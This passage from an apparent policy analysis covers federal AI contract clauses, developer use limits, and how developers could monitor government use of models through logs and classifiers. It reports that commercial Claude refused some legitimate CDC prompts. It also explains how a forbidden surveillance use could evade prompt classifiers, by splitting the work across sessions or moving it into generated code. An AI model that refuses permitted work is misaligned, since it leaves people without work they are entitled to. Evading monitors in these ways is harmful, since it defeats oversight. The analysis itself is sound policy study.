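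The next draft, in June, dropped both the license and the ban on refusals. Jenner & Block had flagged both as major practical concerns for contractors, according to its *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The June text also required GSA to give written notice and a chance to fix problems before ending a contract for cause, as Crowell & Moring noted. But it added a requirement that contractors get attestations from the model's developer and other suppliers that they had implemented the clause, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*.

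Robles (2026), in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*, reported that contractors said the new draft was better but wanted more changes. By August the main complaints were about other matters. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles", which required politically neutral answers.

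GSA issued the final version of its AI contract clause at the end of September as a deviation from its own regulations. Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it in new contracts from October 19. They may also add it to existing contracts. GSA scheduled the update that would bring the clause into the Schedule for November 6, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) noted that the formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, was still to come in late November.

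The final clause still overrides conflicting terms of service, including terms a user accepts by clicking. However, Will's list of changes in the final text includes neither the broad license nor the ban on refusals. Without them, little in the clause conflicts with a developer's ban on surveillance, so such a use limit should survive.

Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model "respond to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". An agency could still argue that a refusal breaches this duty, for example when it asks for the names of people at a protest, because that request seeks factual information. The argument looks weak, because the sentence is mainly about accuracy and requires only reasonable efforts. The clause also requires contractors to report, within seven days, changes that weaken a model's safety guardrails, which would be odd if GSA regarded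 guardrails as a breach.

The final clause lets the government suspend its use of a model at any time, but GSA's general terms forbid the supplier to suspend service over a suspected breach unless the contract allows it.

The AI clause applies to GSA's contracts, so it can cover a military office that orders from the Schedule. It does not apply to the Pentagon's own contracts, where Hegseth's order still calls for the "any lawful use" language that GSA gave up.

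### Privity and sales through another company

All of this assumes that the agency accepted the developer's terms. Under the rule of privity, a contract generally creates rights and duties only for its parties, so Anthropic's agreement with Palantir does not by itself bind the Pentagon.

The same problem arises with much smaller sellers. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on a large developer's model, which the company uses under a click-through agreement it cannot negotiate. Suppose the department uses the tool to find out which employees have been talking to reporters, and the developer's policy forbids that use. The developer can complain only to the small company, which may not know how the department is using the tool.

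The company could have prevented this by copying the limit into its own contract with the department. It has little reason to, since the limit makes its product less attractive and protects someone else's policy. With a longer chain, more companies have to agree. If the developer licenses its model to a cloud platform, the platform supplies a software company, and the software company sells to an agency, all three contracts have to contain the limit. Even if only the last contract omits it, the limit does not bind the agency.

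Government terms reach subcontractors much more easily than a developer's use limits reach the agency. Procurement clauses often require a prime contractor to put the same terms into its subcontracts, but no standard clause applies a developer's use limits to the agency. Wiley reports that contractors must pass the final AI clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate a model that processes government data. Nvidia had argued that such duties should depend on the data, regardless of who built the model. The March draft went further and made the prime contractor responsible for every AI supplier, even one it had no power over. This responsibility, which Tillipman called a "David and Goliath problem", exposed small firms to False Claims Act suits.

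GSA's rules offer a partial solution when a company resells a product under the developer's name. The developer's license can be attached to the reseller's contract, and GSA's standard text then binds the agency to it as the end user. An agency that buys Claude through Carahsoft can therefore be bound by Anthropic's terms even though it pays Carahsoft. This approach is less likely to work for a model inside another product, because the product's maker will usually attach only its own license.

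Attaching the license to the government contract has a drawback for the developer, because GSA's duty to continue performance comes with it. A developer that stays outside the government contract has no promise from the agency, but its agreement with the prime contractor may let it cut off service as soon as it suspects a violation, without proving that the government breached anything. The prime contractor would then have to explain the outage to the agency. The developer would lose that freedom if the prime contractor had passed the government's disputes terms down to it.

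### Where a use limit survives

| Route to sale | Does the limit bind the agency? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct commercial purchase (FAR Part 12) | Yes, by default | The agency can negotiate it away, and the Pentagon has orders to |
| AI feature added to an existing software license | Only if the existing license includes it | The software company's terms usually prevail |
| GSA Schedule, direct or through a reseller | Yes, if GSA accepted the developer's terms | The supplier generally has to keep performing during a dispute |
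| Negotiated contract (FAR Part 15) | Only if the agency agrees to include it | The agency can insist on its own terms |
| Other transaction agreement | Only if the parties negotiate it | No default terms protect the developer |
| Model inside a prime contractor's product | Only if every contract in the chain repeats it | The developer may have no contract with the agency |

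## Who can see how the government uses a model

A developer whose contract limits how the government may use its model still has to detect violations. Whether it can depends mainly on who operates the computers that run the model. The operator can log who sent which prompts and what the model answered, block individual requests, and switch the model off. A developer that hands over a copy of its model usually gives up all of these powers.

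### Where the model runs

| Deployment | Who holds the logs | Does the developer see prompts? | Can it block or stop a use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | Yes, unless the contract restricts this | Yes |
| Classified cloud with the developer's safety stack (OpenAI) | Not public | OpenAI's classifiers apparently do; its staff may | OpenAI says it can |
| Partner's cloud (Claude Gov) | The partner or the Pentagon | No | Only through training, before delivery |
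| Isolated network run by the customer | The customer | No | Only through training, before delivery |
| Device in the field | The military, if it recovers the device | No | Only through training, before delivery |

An agency has the least privacy when it uses the developer's ordinary service. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's protections. Some large customers negotiate an agreement that the developer will not store their prompts. A filter can still block their requests, but the developer has no stored prompts to search if a newspaper reports a suspicious use months later.

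The Pentagon can also put its own platform between its staff and a commercial model, as it does with GenAI.mil. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI announced a custom ChatGPT for that platform, which has three million military and civilian users. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon did not approve an OpenAI product for unclassified work until late August, after months of security testing. When the customer manages the accounts, a developer may receive a request without learning which office sent it. OpenAI would then find it hard to check, for example, the Pentagon's promise that intelligence agencies like the NSA will not use OpenAI's services.

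On a classified network, only people with security clearances may read the prompts. OpenAI's public description of its classified deal leaves out who stores the logs, for how long, and whether OpenAI's staff can search them.

On an isolated network, the customer runs its own copy of the model with no connection to the outside. A monitoring tool built into the software could only save its findings to the customer's disks, so the developer would have to ask the customer for them. A company that publishes its models for anyone to download, as NVIDIA does, also cannot see how customers use them.

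A model on a drone or another device in the field may be out of contact even with its operators, and any records it keeps may be lost with the device. OpenAI's cloud-only rule keeps its models off such devices. The rule does not prevent a cloud model from picking targets and sending them to a drone by radio, although requests to the model would pass through OpenAI's filters.

### What the district court found about Claude Gov

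The best evidence about any military deployment comes from Anthropic's lawsuits, because the government initially accused the company of having too much access. Emil Michael wrote in a March 2 memo that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it had no way to do either. In August the district court treated this as undisputed and noted that the government had largely dropped its argument about backdoors.

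According to the court, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the model is in use. It also cannot update Claude the way ordinary software is updated, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test the new model before they approve it, without Anthropic's supervision.

Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records risk scores for prompts. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores, even though they might point to a breach of the limit it wants enforced. It is unclear what the scores measure. They may concern other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and be of little use for spotting mass surveillance.

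These findings rest largely on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He had a motive to play down the company's access, since a company that cannot reach its model can hardly sabotage a military operation. But the Pentagon controls the systems, so it could have contradicted him, and it offered no evidence that he was wrong.

The facts that helped Anthropic in court also show that it could do little to enforce its own limits. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) quotes the company's evidence that it could influence the model "only prior to operational deployment". The brief also reports that Amodei told the Pentagon he knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed a military operation. His statement is weak evidence that the Pentagon complied with the limits, because Anthropic would not have seen a breach.

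### Built-in refusals and the CDC incident

In September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, seemed to describe a company with much more control. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that they have more than once "stopped Claude from performing tasks requested by government users".

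Both courts can be right because they were describing different controls. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and the model will keep refusing them wherever it runs. This requires no access after delivery, but it also does not tell the developer what users request. If Claude Gov refuses a request on a partner's cloud, the user sees the refusal and the partner may log it, but Anthropic does not learn of the request.

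The best-documented refusals also involved a different product. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The refused prompts were probably about dangerous diseases, since Anthropic blocks help with biological weapons and a disease agency has good reasons to ask many of the same questions. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC. The district court saw no sign that the CDC suspected Anthropic of malice or carelessness, or was unhappy with the solution.

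Claude Gov has different guardrails from the commercial version, which may refuse to work with classified material, for example. Anthropic told the appeals court that it trained Claude Gov to handle such material. The CDC's experience is therefore a poor guide to what Claude Gov would refuse, but it does show that a developer's safeguards can unintentionally interfere with legitimate government work.

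The two courts also applied different statutes. The district court considered a statute covering the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and found no reason to expect that of Anthropic. The statute before the D.C. Circuit is broader and covers manipulation of a product's design by "any person". Anthropic's inability to alter the model already in use therefore mattered less, because the company would still design the next one. The Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", the majority wrote in a passage quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The district court had been less concerned about future models, since the Pentagon decides when to deploy them. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argues that the full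 D.C. Circuit will likely rehear the case.

Training can enforce some use limits on a network that the developer cannot see. But the developer has to anticipate what forbidden requests will look like, and the Pentagon can reject the model if it refuses too much in testing. Training also helps little when a forbidden request looks the same as a permitted one.

### OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff

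OpenAI says its arrangement allows it to "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". It relies partly on classifiers, which are programs that estimate whether a request or an answer belongs to a forbidden category. It also promises to station security-cleared engineers with the government and to keep cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop".

If the classifiers run on every prompt and send their results to OpenAI's staff, the company can see far more than Anthropic could. OpenAI has not published enough to show whether they do either. A classifier can block requests inside a classified network without sending the developer any information, and Claude Gov's monitor recorded scores that never reached Anthropic. To verify anything independently, OpenAI would need to receive the results without asking the Pentagon for them each time.

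The promise of cleared staff is also hard to assess. A clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets, but the government still decides which secrets that person needs to know. Anthropic had cleared personnel and a Top Secret facility clearance, which it received after 18 months of vetting, but it still could not see the Pentagon's prompts. An OpenAI engineer who helps one Army unit set up a model may learn a lot about that unit's work but nothing about what a neighboring office is doing.

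"In the loop" could mean that a researcher reads flagged prompts every morning, or only advises on the next version of the filter. OpenAI has not announced how many people will do this work, what they can read, or whether they can stop a use they think is forbidden. Secrecy rules would also apply to anything they found, so an engineer who discovered a breach could not simply describe it to an uncleared manager or lawyer. OpenAI would need cleared people senior enough to decide what to do.

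Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, as the district court recounts. He wrote it within hours of losing the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so he was hardly neutral. OpenAI's claim to have better safeguards than Anthropic had is plausible with respect to visibility, because Anthropic had almost no visibility after delivery. The published terms do not support OpenAI's much stronger claim that it can verify compliance.

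### How many alarms a classifier would raise

Even a developer that can read every prompt has to find the few that matter. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a military system handles a million requests a day and ten of them are forbidden. A classifier catches 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest:

- True alarms: 90% of 10 is 9.
- False alarms: 0.1% of 999,990 is about 1,000.
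- Share of alarms that are true: 9 out of about 1,009, or 0.9%.

A reviewer who opened an alarm at random would almost always find permitted work. Reviewing the day's alarms at five minutes each would take 84 hours, the full working day of ten or eleven people with clearances. The classifier would also miss one forbidden request a day.

The false alarms outnumber the true ones because forbidden requests are so rare. If a tenth of all requests were forbidden, about 99% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct.

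Suppose a slower, more capable model rereads the 1,009 flagged requests as a second check. If it keeps eight of the nine true alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones, about 58 cases a day would remain, which one person could review in five hours. The volume of alarms is therefore not a decisive objection to monitoring, provided the Pentagon lets someone from the developer read the flagged requests.

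False alarms do more damage if the classifier blocks requests automatically. In the example, it would refuse about 1,000 permitted requests every day, some of them perhaps in the middle of an operation. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the CDC's refused prompts against Anthropic, so a developer has good reason to avoid such mistakes. It can set the classifier to block only requests that are almost certainly forbidden, but more forbidden requests will then get through.

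### Why a single request may not reveal its purpose

A forbidden request often looks the same as a permitted one, contrary to the assumption in the example. The office that wants the names of people at a protest, for instance, could split the search into three sessions, one to find the phones, one to trace them home and one to match the addresses to names. Investigators looking for foreign agents near a military base might send the same three requests. The prompts need not mention a protest or whether the phones belong to Americans.

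The office could also ask the model to write a program that does all of this and then run the program on another computer. The location records would never pass through the model, and the developer would see only a request for ordinary data-processing code.

A limit on autonomous weapons is even harder to monitor from prompts, because whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what happens after the model answers. Suppose a model ranks the vehicles in a drone's video by how likely they are to be enemy launchers. It gives the same ranking whether an officer studies the list before deciding to attack or the software sends the first entry straight to a weapon. Even with complete logs of the model's work, the developer couldn't tell which happened without knowing how the rest of the system works.

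A classifier may also flag permitted requests that only describe forbidden acts. For example, a Pentagon lawyer might paste in a surveillance plan to ask whether it is legal, or an officer might write a massacre into a war game.

A developer can learn more from a whole session than from one prompt, especially when the model works for hours as an agent and opens files itself. It can learn still more by following one office's use of the model over several weeks. But this requires logs that link requests to particular users, and an intelligence agency would be very reluctant to share those with a company. Even with the logs, the developer might have to ask the agency what the work was for and rely on its answer.

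### How else a breach might come to light

If the developer cannot monitor the model, and the contract does not provide for independent auditors, the developer depends on other people to discover a breach. The people most likely to notice one are the model's users, mostly soldiers, analysts and contractors, who generally may not tell a software company about classified work. They can go to an inspector general or to Congress, but those channels are mainly for illegal conduct, waste and abuse of authority. A use can break a developer's limit and still be legal, so an analyst who is worried about it may have no grounds to report it there.

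Journalists have found out more about the contracts than about what the Pentagon does with the models. The documents The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit came out more than a year after the July 2025 agreements, and they show what the Pentagon asked for but not how anyone used the models. The Washington Post's reporting that Claude proposed targets in the war with Iran came closer to describing actual use, but it concerned a major war and a system with many users. A small office that analyzes data on Americans would be easier to keep secret.

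Outsiders can also look for traces of AI in what governments publish. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. The detector flagged almost no text in documents from 2021, before chatbots were widely available. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. The American source with the highest score was *Military Review*, an Army journal, in which the detector flagged an average of 10% of each document. It found no signal in releases from the White House science office or in AI-related documents in the Federal Register.

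This method needs no cooperation from the government, which is useful because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish the inventories of AI uses that other agencies must. But the method detects AI-written text, and a list of protesters or targets is unlikely to appear in a public document. It also cannot yet reliably identify whose model produced a text, so Anthropic could not use it to show that an agency had used Claude. Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that detectors are brittle and that detector scores do not justify confident claims about individual documents.

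A developer can also ask the prime contractor, which may know much more about how the military uses the model. Anthropic appears to have done this once, and the Pentagon held it against the company. In his March memo, Michael complained that Anthropic's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. He later explained in a declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software.

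The district court found the record unclear on whether the executive was concerned about Claude's ability to do the job, the legality or morality of the operation, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, Amodei had confirmed that the company did not object to the use.

The D.C. Circuit took the episode more seriously. It described a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation, and accepted that the dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without the executive's words, which neither side has made public.

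Asking the prime contractor is a natural first step for a developer that cannot see any prompts and wants to check whether the government has kept to a use limit. After this case, other developers may hesitate to ask.

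## Defense cybersecurity clauses and the record of self-attestation

A developer that cannot see how an agency uses its model has to take the agency's word that it is keeping to a use limit. The Pentagon's experience with its suppliers suggests that such assurances may be unreliable. When it finally sent people to check suppliers' cybersecurity, many had not done what they had promised.

### The 7012 clause and the 110 requirements

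Suppliers' cybersecurity duties come mainly from a standard clause, DFARS 252.204-7012 (the "7012 clause"). It appears in most defense contracts, but not in those that buy only off-the-shelf products. It covers sensitive unclassified information that a contractor keeps on its own computers, such as engineering drawings of an aircraft part. The contractor must protect those computers according to NIST SP 800-171, report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovery, and give the Pentagon access to the equipment it needs for a forensic analysis. The contractor must also include the clause in any subcontract that involves the same information.

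The National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. Some are technical, such as multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), logs of user activity, and prompt fixes for known software flaws. Others concern training, locked doors and paperwork. Assessors divide them into 320 smaller checks. The requirements apply to the systems that handle the protected information, so a company can reduce its costs by keeping that information in a small, separate part of its network. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits outside assessors for the Pentagon, did this for its own network. It still had to hire an outside security provider and write many policies and plans.

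The Pentagon has applied the 110 requirements since 2016, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The requirements became mandatory by the end of 2017. At first, companies were not scored or routinely inspected. A company bidding on a contract only represented that it would meet the requirements. A rule that took effect on November 30, 2020 also required the company to assess itself and post its score in a Pentagon database before it could win a contract, but set no passing score.

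A company starts with 110 points and subtracts five, three or one for each requirement it does not meet, depending on how serious the gap is. The possible deductions add up to 313, so the lowest score is −203. Suppose a machine shop meets all but five of the requirements:

- It has no multifactor authentication: −5
- It is slow to fix known software flaws: −5
- Its employees have more access than their jobs require: −3
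- Its computers do not lock when left idle: −1
- It does not limit failed login attempts: −1

The shop scores 110 − 15 = 95, although someone who stole one employee's password could probably access most of its files. Another company could meet 88 of the 110 requirements and score zero, if the 22 it missed were each worth five points.

The score also depends on who fills in the form. If the shop's manager counts the multifactor login requirement as met because a system is on order, the shop posts a score of 100. A contracting officer who looks up the score sees only the 100.

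### What inspectors found

In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general audited nine contractors and found that they were not meeting many of the requirements, including basic ones such as multifactor authentication and strong passwords. The inspector general also criticized Pentagon officials for sending out documents without marking them as needing protection, keeping inconsistent records of the information they shared, and failing to verify that contractors' networks were secure. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker 2024) concludes from the audit that self-certification was not enough to ensure compliance. Nine companies are too few to estimate how common the failures were, but the audit did show that a signed contract was poor evidence of a secure network.

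The Pentagon then set up its own team, the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, to inspect contractors. A 2022 Pentagon report on audits of 117 suppliers found hundreds of requirements still unmet. Each supplier had 110 requirements to meet, or 12,870 in total, so if "hundreds" counts each failure at each company, the suppliers had met more than nine-tenths of them. However, the contracts called for all 110, and missing a single five-point requirement can be enough to let an attacker in.

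Schoemaker also cites a survey of 300 defense suppliers from the same year, in which 70% claimed to comply on the basis of a self-assessment but only 13% met the minimum requirements. Because this was a survey, the 13% presumably also comes from what the suppliers reported. If so, the gap is between a general claim and more detailed answers, and an inspector might have found a compliance rate above or below 13%.

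The best measure of how far self-attestation can be trusted would be a comparison of a company's own score with an inspector's score for the same network, but none of these figures provides one. The Cyber AB describes one such case from its own experience. It assessed itself, paid for a practice assessment, and then had the Pentagon's team inspect it. It admits that its self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor and attention to detail" of the two later assessments.

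It blames a conflict of interest. The employees who assess a company's security are usually the ones who run it, so every gap they report to their bosses can look like their own failure. This can inflate a score even if nobody means to lie. Outright false scores also occur and can lead to penalties under the False Claims Act. For example, an Alabama contractor settled for about $507,000, according to Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update*.

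The Cyber AB has a large interest in this debate because its role depends on outside assessments. But that role also gave it good reason to assess itself carefully, and it still missed things.

Later reviews looked more at the Pentagon's own performance. In 2023 the inspector general found that, despite written guidance, Pentagon staff did not consistently complete training on sensitive unclassified information or effectively check that contractors completed theirs. GAO's 2021 and 2026 reports on the new certification program dealt with planning and management, so they do not show whether contractors' networks had improved.

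### From three assessment levels to CMMC

The Pentagon first responded to the 2019 audit by sorting assessments into three levels of confidence. A company's own assessment gave low confidence. A Pentagon review of the company's security plan, with interviews of its staff, gave medium confidence, and only an on-site inspection gave high confidence. The labels fairly described the evidence, but most contractors could stay at the lowest level.

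The certification program, CMMC, was much more ambitious. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 had required the Pentagon to develop a cybersecurity framework for its contractors. Under the first plan, 221,286 companies would have needed an outside assessment before they could win a contract. The Pentagon could not inspect that many companies itself, so it planned to accredit private assessors, whom the companies would choose and pay.

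Contractors and some agencies objected to the bureaucracy and the cost. Small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the defense industry, were especially worried about paying for assessments. In an op-ed shortly before he became secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall argued that a private assessor would in effect decide which companies could bid on a contract, and that only the government should make that decision.

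After about 850 public comments, the Pentagon announced a simpler program in November 2021. It reduced the number of companies that needed an outside assessment to 78,085, a cut of 65%. The rest would go on assessing themselves. The Pentagon finished the rule that established the revised program in October 2024:

| CMMC level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses the company |
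|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | An accredited outside firm every three years if the information is defense-related; otherwise the company itself |
| 3 | The most critical sensitive information | 134 | The Pentagon's own team, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. Level 2 allows some gaps for a limited time. A company needs a score of at least 88 to post a "conditional" status, according to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*. The machine shop with 95 points would meet that minimum, but it would have to fix its three most serious gaps first, because the rules let companies postpone almost no requirement worth more than one point.

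The Pentagon estimated that a self-assessment would cost a company about $14,300 a year, compared with $37,000 for an outside assessment and certification. Across the roughly 80,000 companies, the difference comes to about $1.8 billion a year. These estimates exclude the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, which for many companies is the larger expense.

A company that met the requirements when its contracts first called for them had already paid most of that expense, so its new cost would be the assessment. When established contractors say that certification would force them to spend heavily on security, some are probably describing work they had already promised to do. Newcomers to defense work, however, would face both costs at once.

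### The start in November 2025 and the suspension

CMMC began to appear in contracts on November 10, 2025, more than six years after the inspector general's audit. The Pentagon planned to phase it in over three years. Phase I relied mainly on self-assessments, with the new annual affirmations. Phase II, due on November 10, 2026, would have made outside assessments a general condition for Level 2 contracts.

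On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phase II and all later milestones, according to the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). The 7012 clause and the Phase I self-assessments remained in force, and the Pentagon promised "select government-led assessments" in the meantime. A second memo told contracting officers to remove the requirements for outside assessment from solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change, the legal blog Byte Back (2026) reported.

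The Pentagon's main reason for suspending CMMC Phase II requirements was the burden on small companies. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Edwards, 2026) describes the figures in the Small Business Administration reports that the Pentagon relied on: more than 100,000 small firms affected, and costs of up to about $600,000. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, also said there were too few assessors to do all the necessary evaluations before November (Department of War, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026).

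GAO had warned about this shortage in March. It found that the Pentagon had not documented how it would deal with a lack of assessors, and that officials expected to manage the problem by waiving assessments. GAO cautioned that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose.

The Cyber AB counted over 110 assessment firms in August 2026, up from the 92 that GAO reported for December 2025. Those firms had certified about 2,000 contractors at Level 2 since early 2025, less than 3% of the 78,085 that would eventually need certification. Assessing all of them every three years would take about 26,000 assessments a year, so each of the 110 firms would have to complete nearly one every working day.

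The Cyber AB replies that this capacity was never supposed to exist by November 2026. The program would not have applied in full until late 2028, and the number of assessors was growing. The Cyber AB also argues that the Pentagon has only three ways to check its suppliers: trust their self-assessments, inspect them itself, or have accredited outsiders do it. In its view, self-assessment has failed even with the threat of False Claims Act suits, and the Pentagon cannot build a large enough force to do the inspections itself.

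A task force had 60 days to review the program, and Davies committed to publishing its report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). The Pentagon also asked the industry for comments, including ideas for making better use of self-attestation, the SBA Office of Advocacy noted.

The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses. In September, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported Davies as saying that over half of the respondents supported the pause and some kind of reform. This is not surprising, since most of those with a reason to reply were companies that would have had to pay for assessments. The assessors asked how the Pentagon would now prove that its suppliers were following the rules. Davies called this "something that we need to resolve".

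Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October. There is no sign that the Pentagon reinstated Phase II by November 10. For now, most contractors with sensitive information are again attesting to their own compliance. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* warns that false scores remain a legal risk.

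Some contractors are getting certified anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, had a Level 2 certification or were still working toward one. A certificate can still help a company win work. But *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two other surveys, from August, that suggest companies still claim more than they can demonstrate. The sponsors, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, also sell compliance products or services, so they benefit if contractors worry about this.

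### The 2024 paper on lessons for AI

Schoemaker's paper was an early attempt to apply this record to AI. He wrote it in the spring of 2024 as an Air Force major on a fellowship at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. President Biden had recently issued an executive order on AI, and the White House budget office had told agencies to put AI risk standards into their contracts. Schoemaker asked how the government could make its suppliers follow such standards. He expected that, without better checks, compliance would be as poor as it had been in cybersecurity.

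He mainly recommended matching the amount of checking to the risk. The budget office's guidance applied the same minimum standards to an AI-controlled sorting arm on an assembly line and to the AI that guides a missile. He thought only riskier systems should need an outside audit, because auditing everyone under CMMC had proved expensive. He also recommended training for contracting staff and a duty to report AI incidents.

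Despite CMMC's troubles, Schoemaker had some hope for using private auditors for AI. His model was FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services, in which a private auditor examines one product and reports to the government, which decides whether to approve it. FedRAMP needs far fewer audits than CMMC would, and each covers a single service instead of a company's whole security practice. He thought the same method could work for AI because companies usually sell it as a product too.

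The policies he was writing about are no longer in effect. Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and new guidance replaced the budget office's memo that April. But Congress has since taken up the general approach. The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) reports that the defense act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI and require contractors to follow it as well as CMMC. The article notes that CMMC also began with a provision in a defense act and took years to reach contracts.

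The paper and the new law both concern a government that checks its suppliers. Schoemaker did not consider suppliers checking the government, and one of his recommendations would work badly in that case. He wanted the government to keep the final decision on whether a company complies. If auditors examined whether an agency had complied with a use limit, the same rule would let the government decide whether it had broken its own promise.

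### Whether a use limit is easier to keep

The cybersecurity record could understate how well use limits can work. Contractors failed to meet the 110 requirements partly because doing so takes money, skilled staff and constant upkeep. A company can be in breach because an employee left and nobody closed their account. An agency can keep a promise not to use a model for mass surveillance without buying or maintaining anything, so the most innocent explanation for the contractors' failures mostly does not apply.

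An agency that complies with a use limit gives up a use it may consider important, and the pressure to go ahead is likely to be greatest in an emergency. A contractor that neglects its software updates seldom wants an insecure network, whereas an agency that breaks a use limit may well want the result, and its lawyers may have concluded that the limit does not cover it. The record of neglected security controls is therefore little help in estimating how often agencies would break use limits.

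Agencies can also break a limit because their staff have never heard of it. GAO reports that the Pentagon introduced a voluntary online course on its CMMC cybersecurity rules for contracting and acquisition staff in February 2025. Program officials thought it would be useful for about 113,000 people to take the course within a year of the program's start. By September 2025, two months before the start, 267 had taken it. Many more people would need to know about a use limit, including everyone who uses GenAI.mil, and few of them will ever read a contract with a developer.

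Checking compliance with a use limit should be easier than CMMC in one respect, because the developer has far fewer organizations to check. CMMC ran into trouble largely because the Pentagon had to assess tens of thousands of companies. A developer would have to monitor perhaps a few dozen Pentagon offices that work with the kind of data or weapons the limit concerns. A small team with clearances could do that if the Pentagon gave it access.

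### What an inspector could check

The comparison is weakest on verification, because most of the 110 requirements describe the condition of a network. An assessor can try to log in without a second proof of identity, compare the list of user accounts with the list of employees, or ask for last month's vulnerability scan. A missing control will usually still be missing when the assessor arrives, and a company that installs it the week before has at least improved its security.

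A forbidden use may last only an hour and leave the model and the computers looking the same, so an assessor who visits later can find it only through records. An agency that wants to hide a use has a reason not to keep those records. Davies has criticized CMMC for giving only a "point-in-time check" of a contractor's security. A developer would learn even less from such a visit about how an agency had used a model during the rest of the year.

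Proving that something never happened is also harder than proving that a control is in place. A contractor can show an assessor its multifactor login. To prove that it had never used a model for mass surveillance, an agency would have to open all of its work with the model to inspection, and much of that work may be secret. The agency could have good reasons to refuse even if it had kept its promise, so the developer would learn little from a refusal.

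Some parts of a use limit can be written as conditions that an assessor could inspect, such as whether a filter is on, which offices have accounts, and whether the system keeps logs that its users cannot delete. NIST SP 800-171 already includes requirements for access and logging, so assessors know how to test such conditions. Passing these tests would make a hidden breach of the limit harder, much as good cybersecurity makes an intrusion harder, but it would not show that no breach had occurred.

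An assessor could find out in an afternoon whether an office's analysts need a second proof of identity to log in. To find out whether those analysts had used an AI model to list the people at a protest, the assessor would need the right clearance and the logs from that week, and even complete logs might show only ordinary-looking requests.

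## False Claims Act cases over cybersecurity promises

The main penalty for contractors that lie about their cybersecurity comes from the False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War to deal with fraudulent suppliers. In October 2021 the Justice Department started an initiative to use the Act against companies that misrepresent their security, and it has since announced settlements as large as $13 million. But there have been few settlements, and most began with an employee who knew the company was breaking its promises and could earn a share of the money by reporting it.

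### What the government has to prove

A claim under the Act is a request for federal money, such as an invoice. The Act covers other transaction agreements as well as FAR contracts, because companies send the government invoices under both. To win, the government must prove that a claim was false, that the company knew it, and that the falsehood was material, meaning it mattered to the decision to pay.

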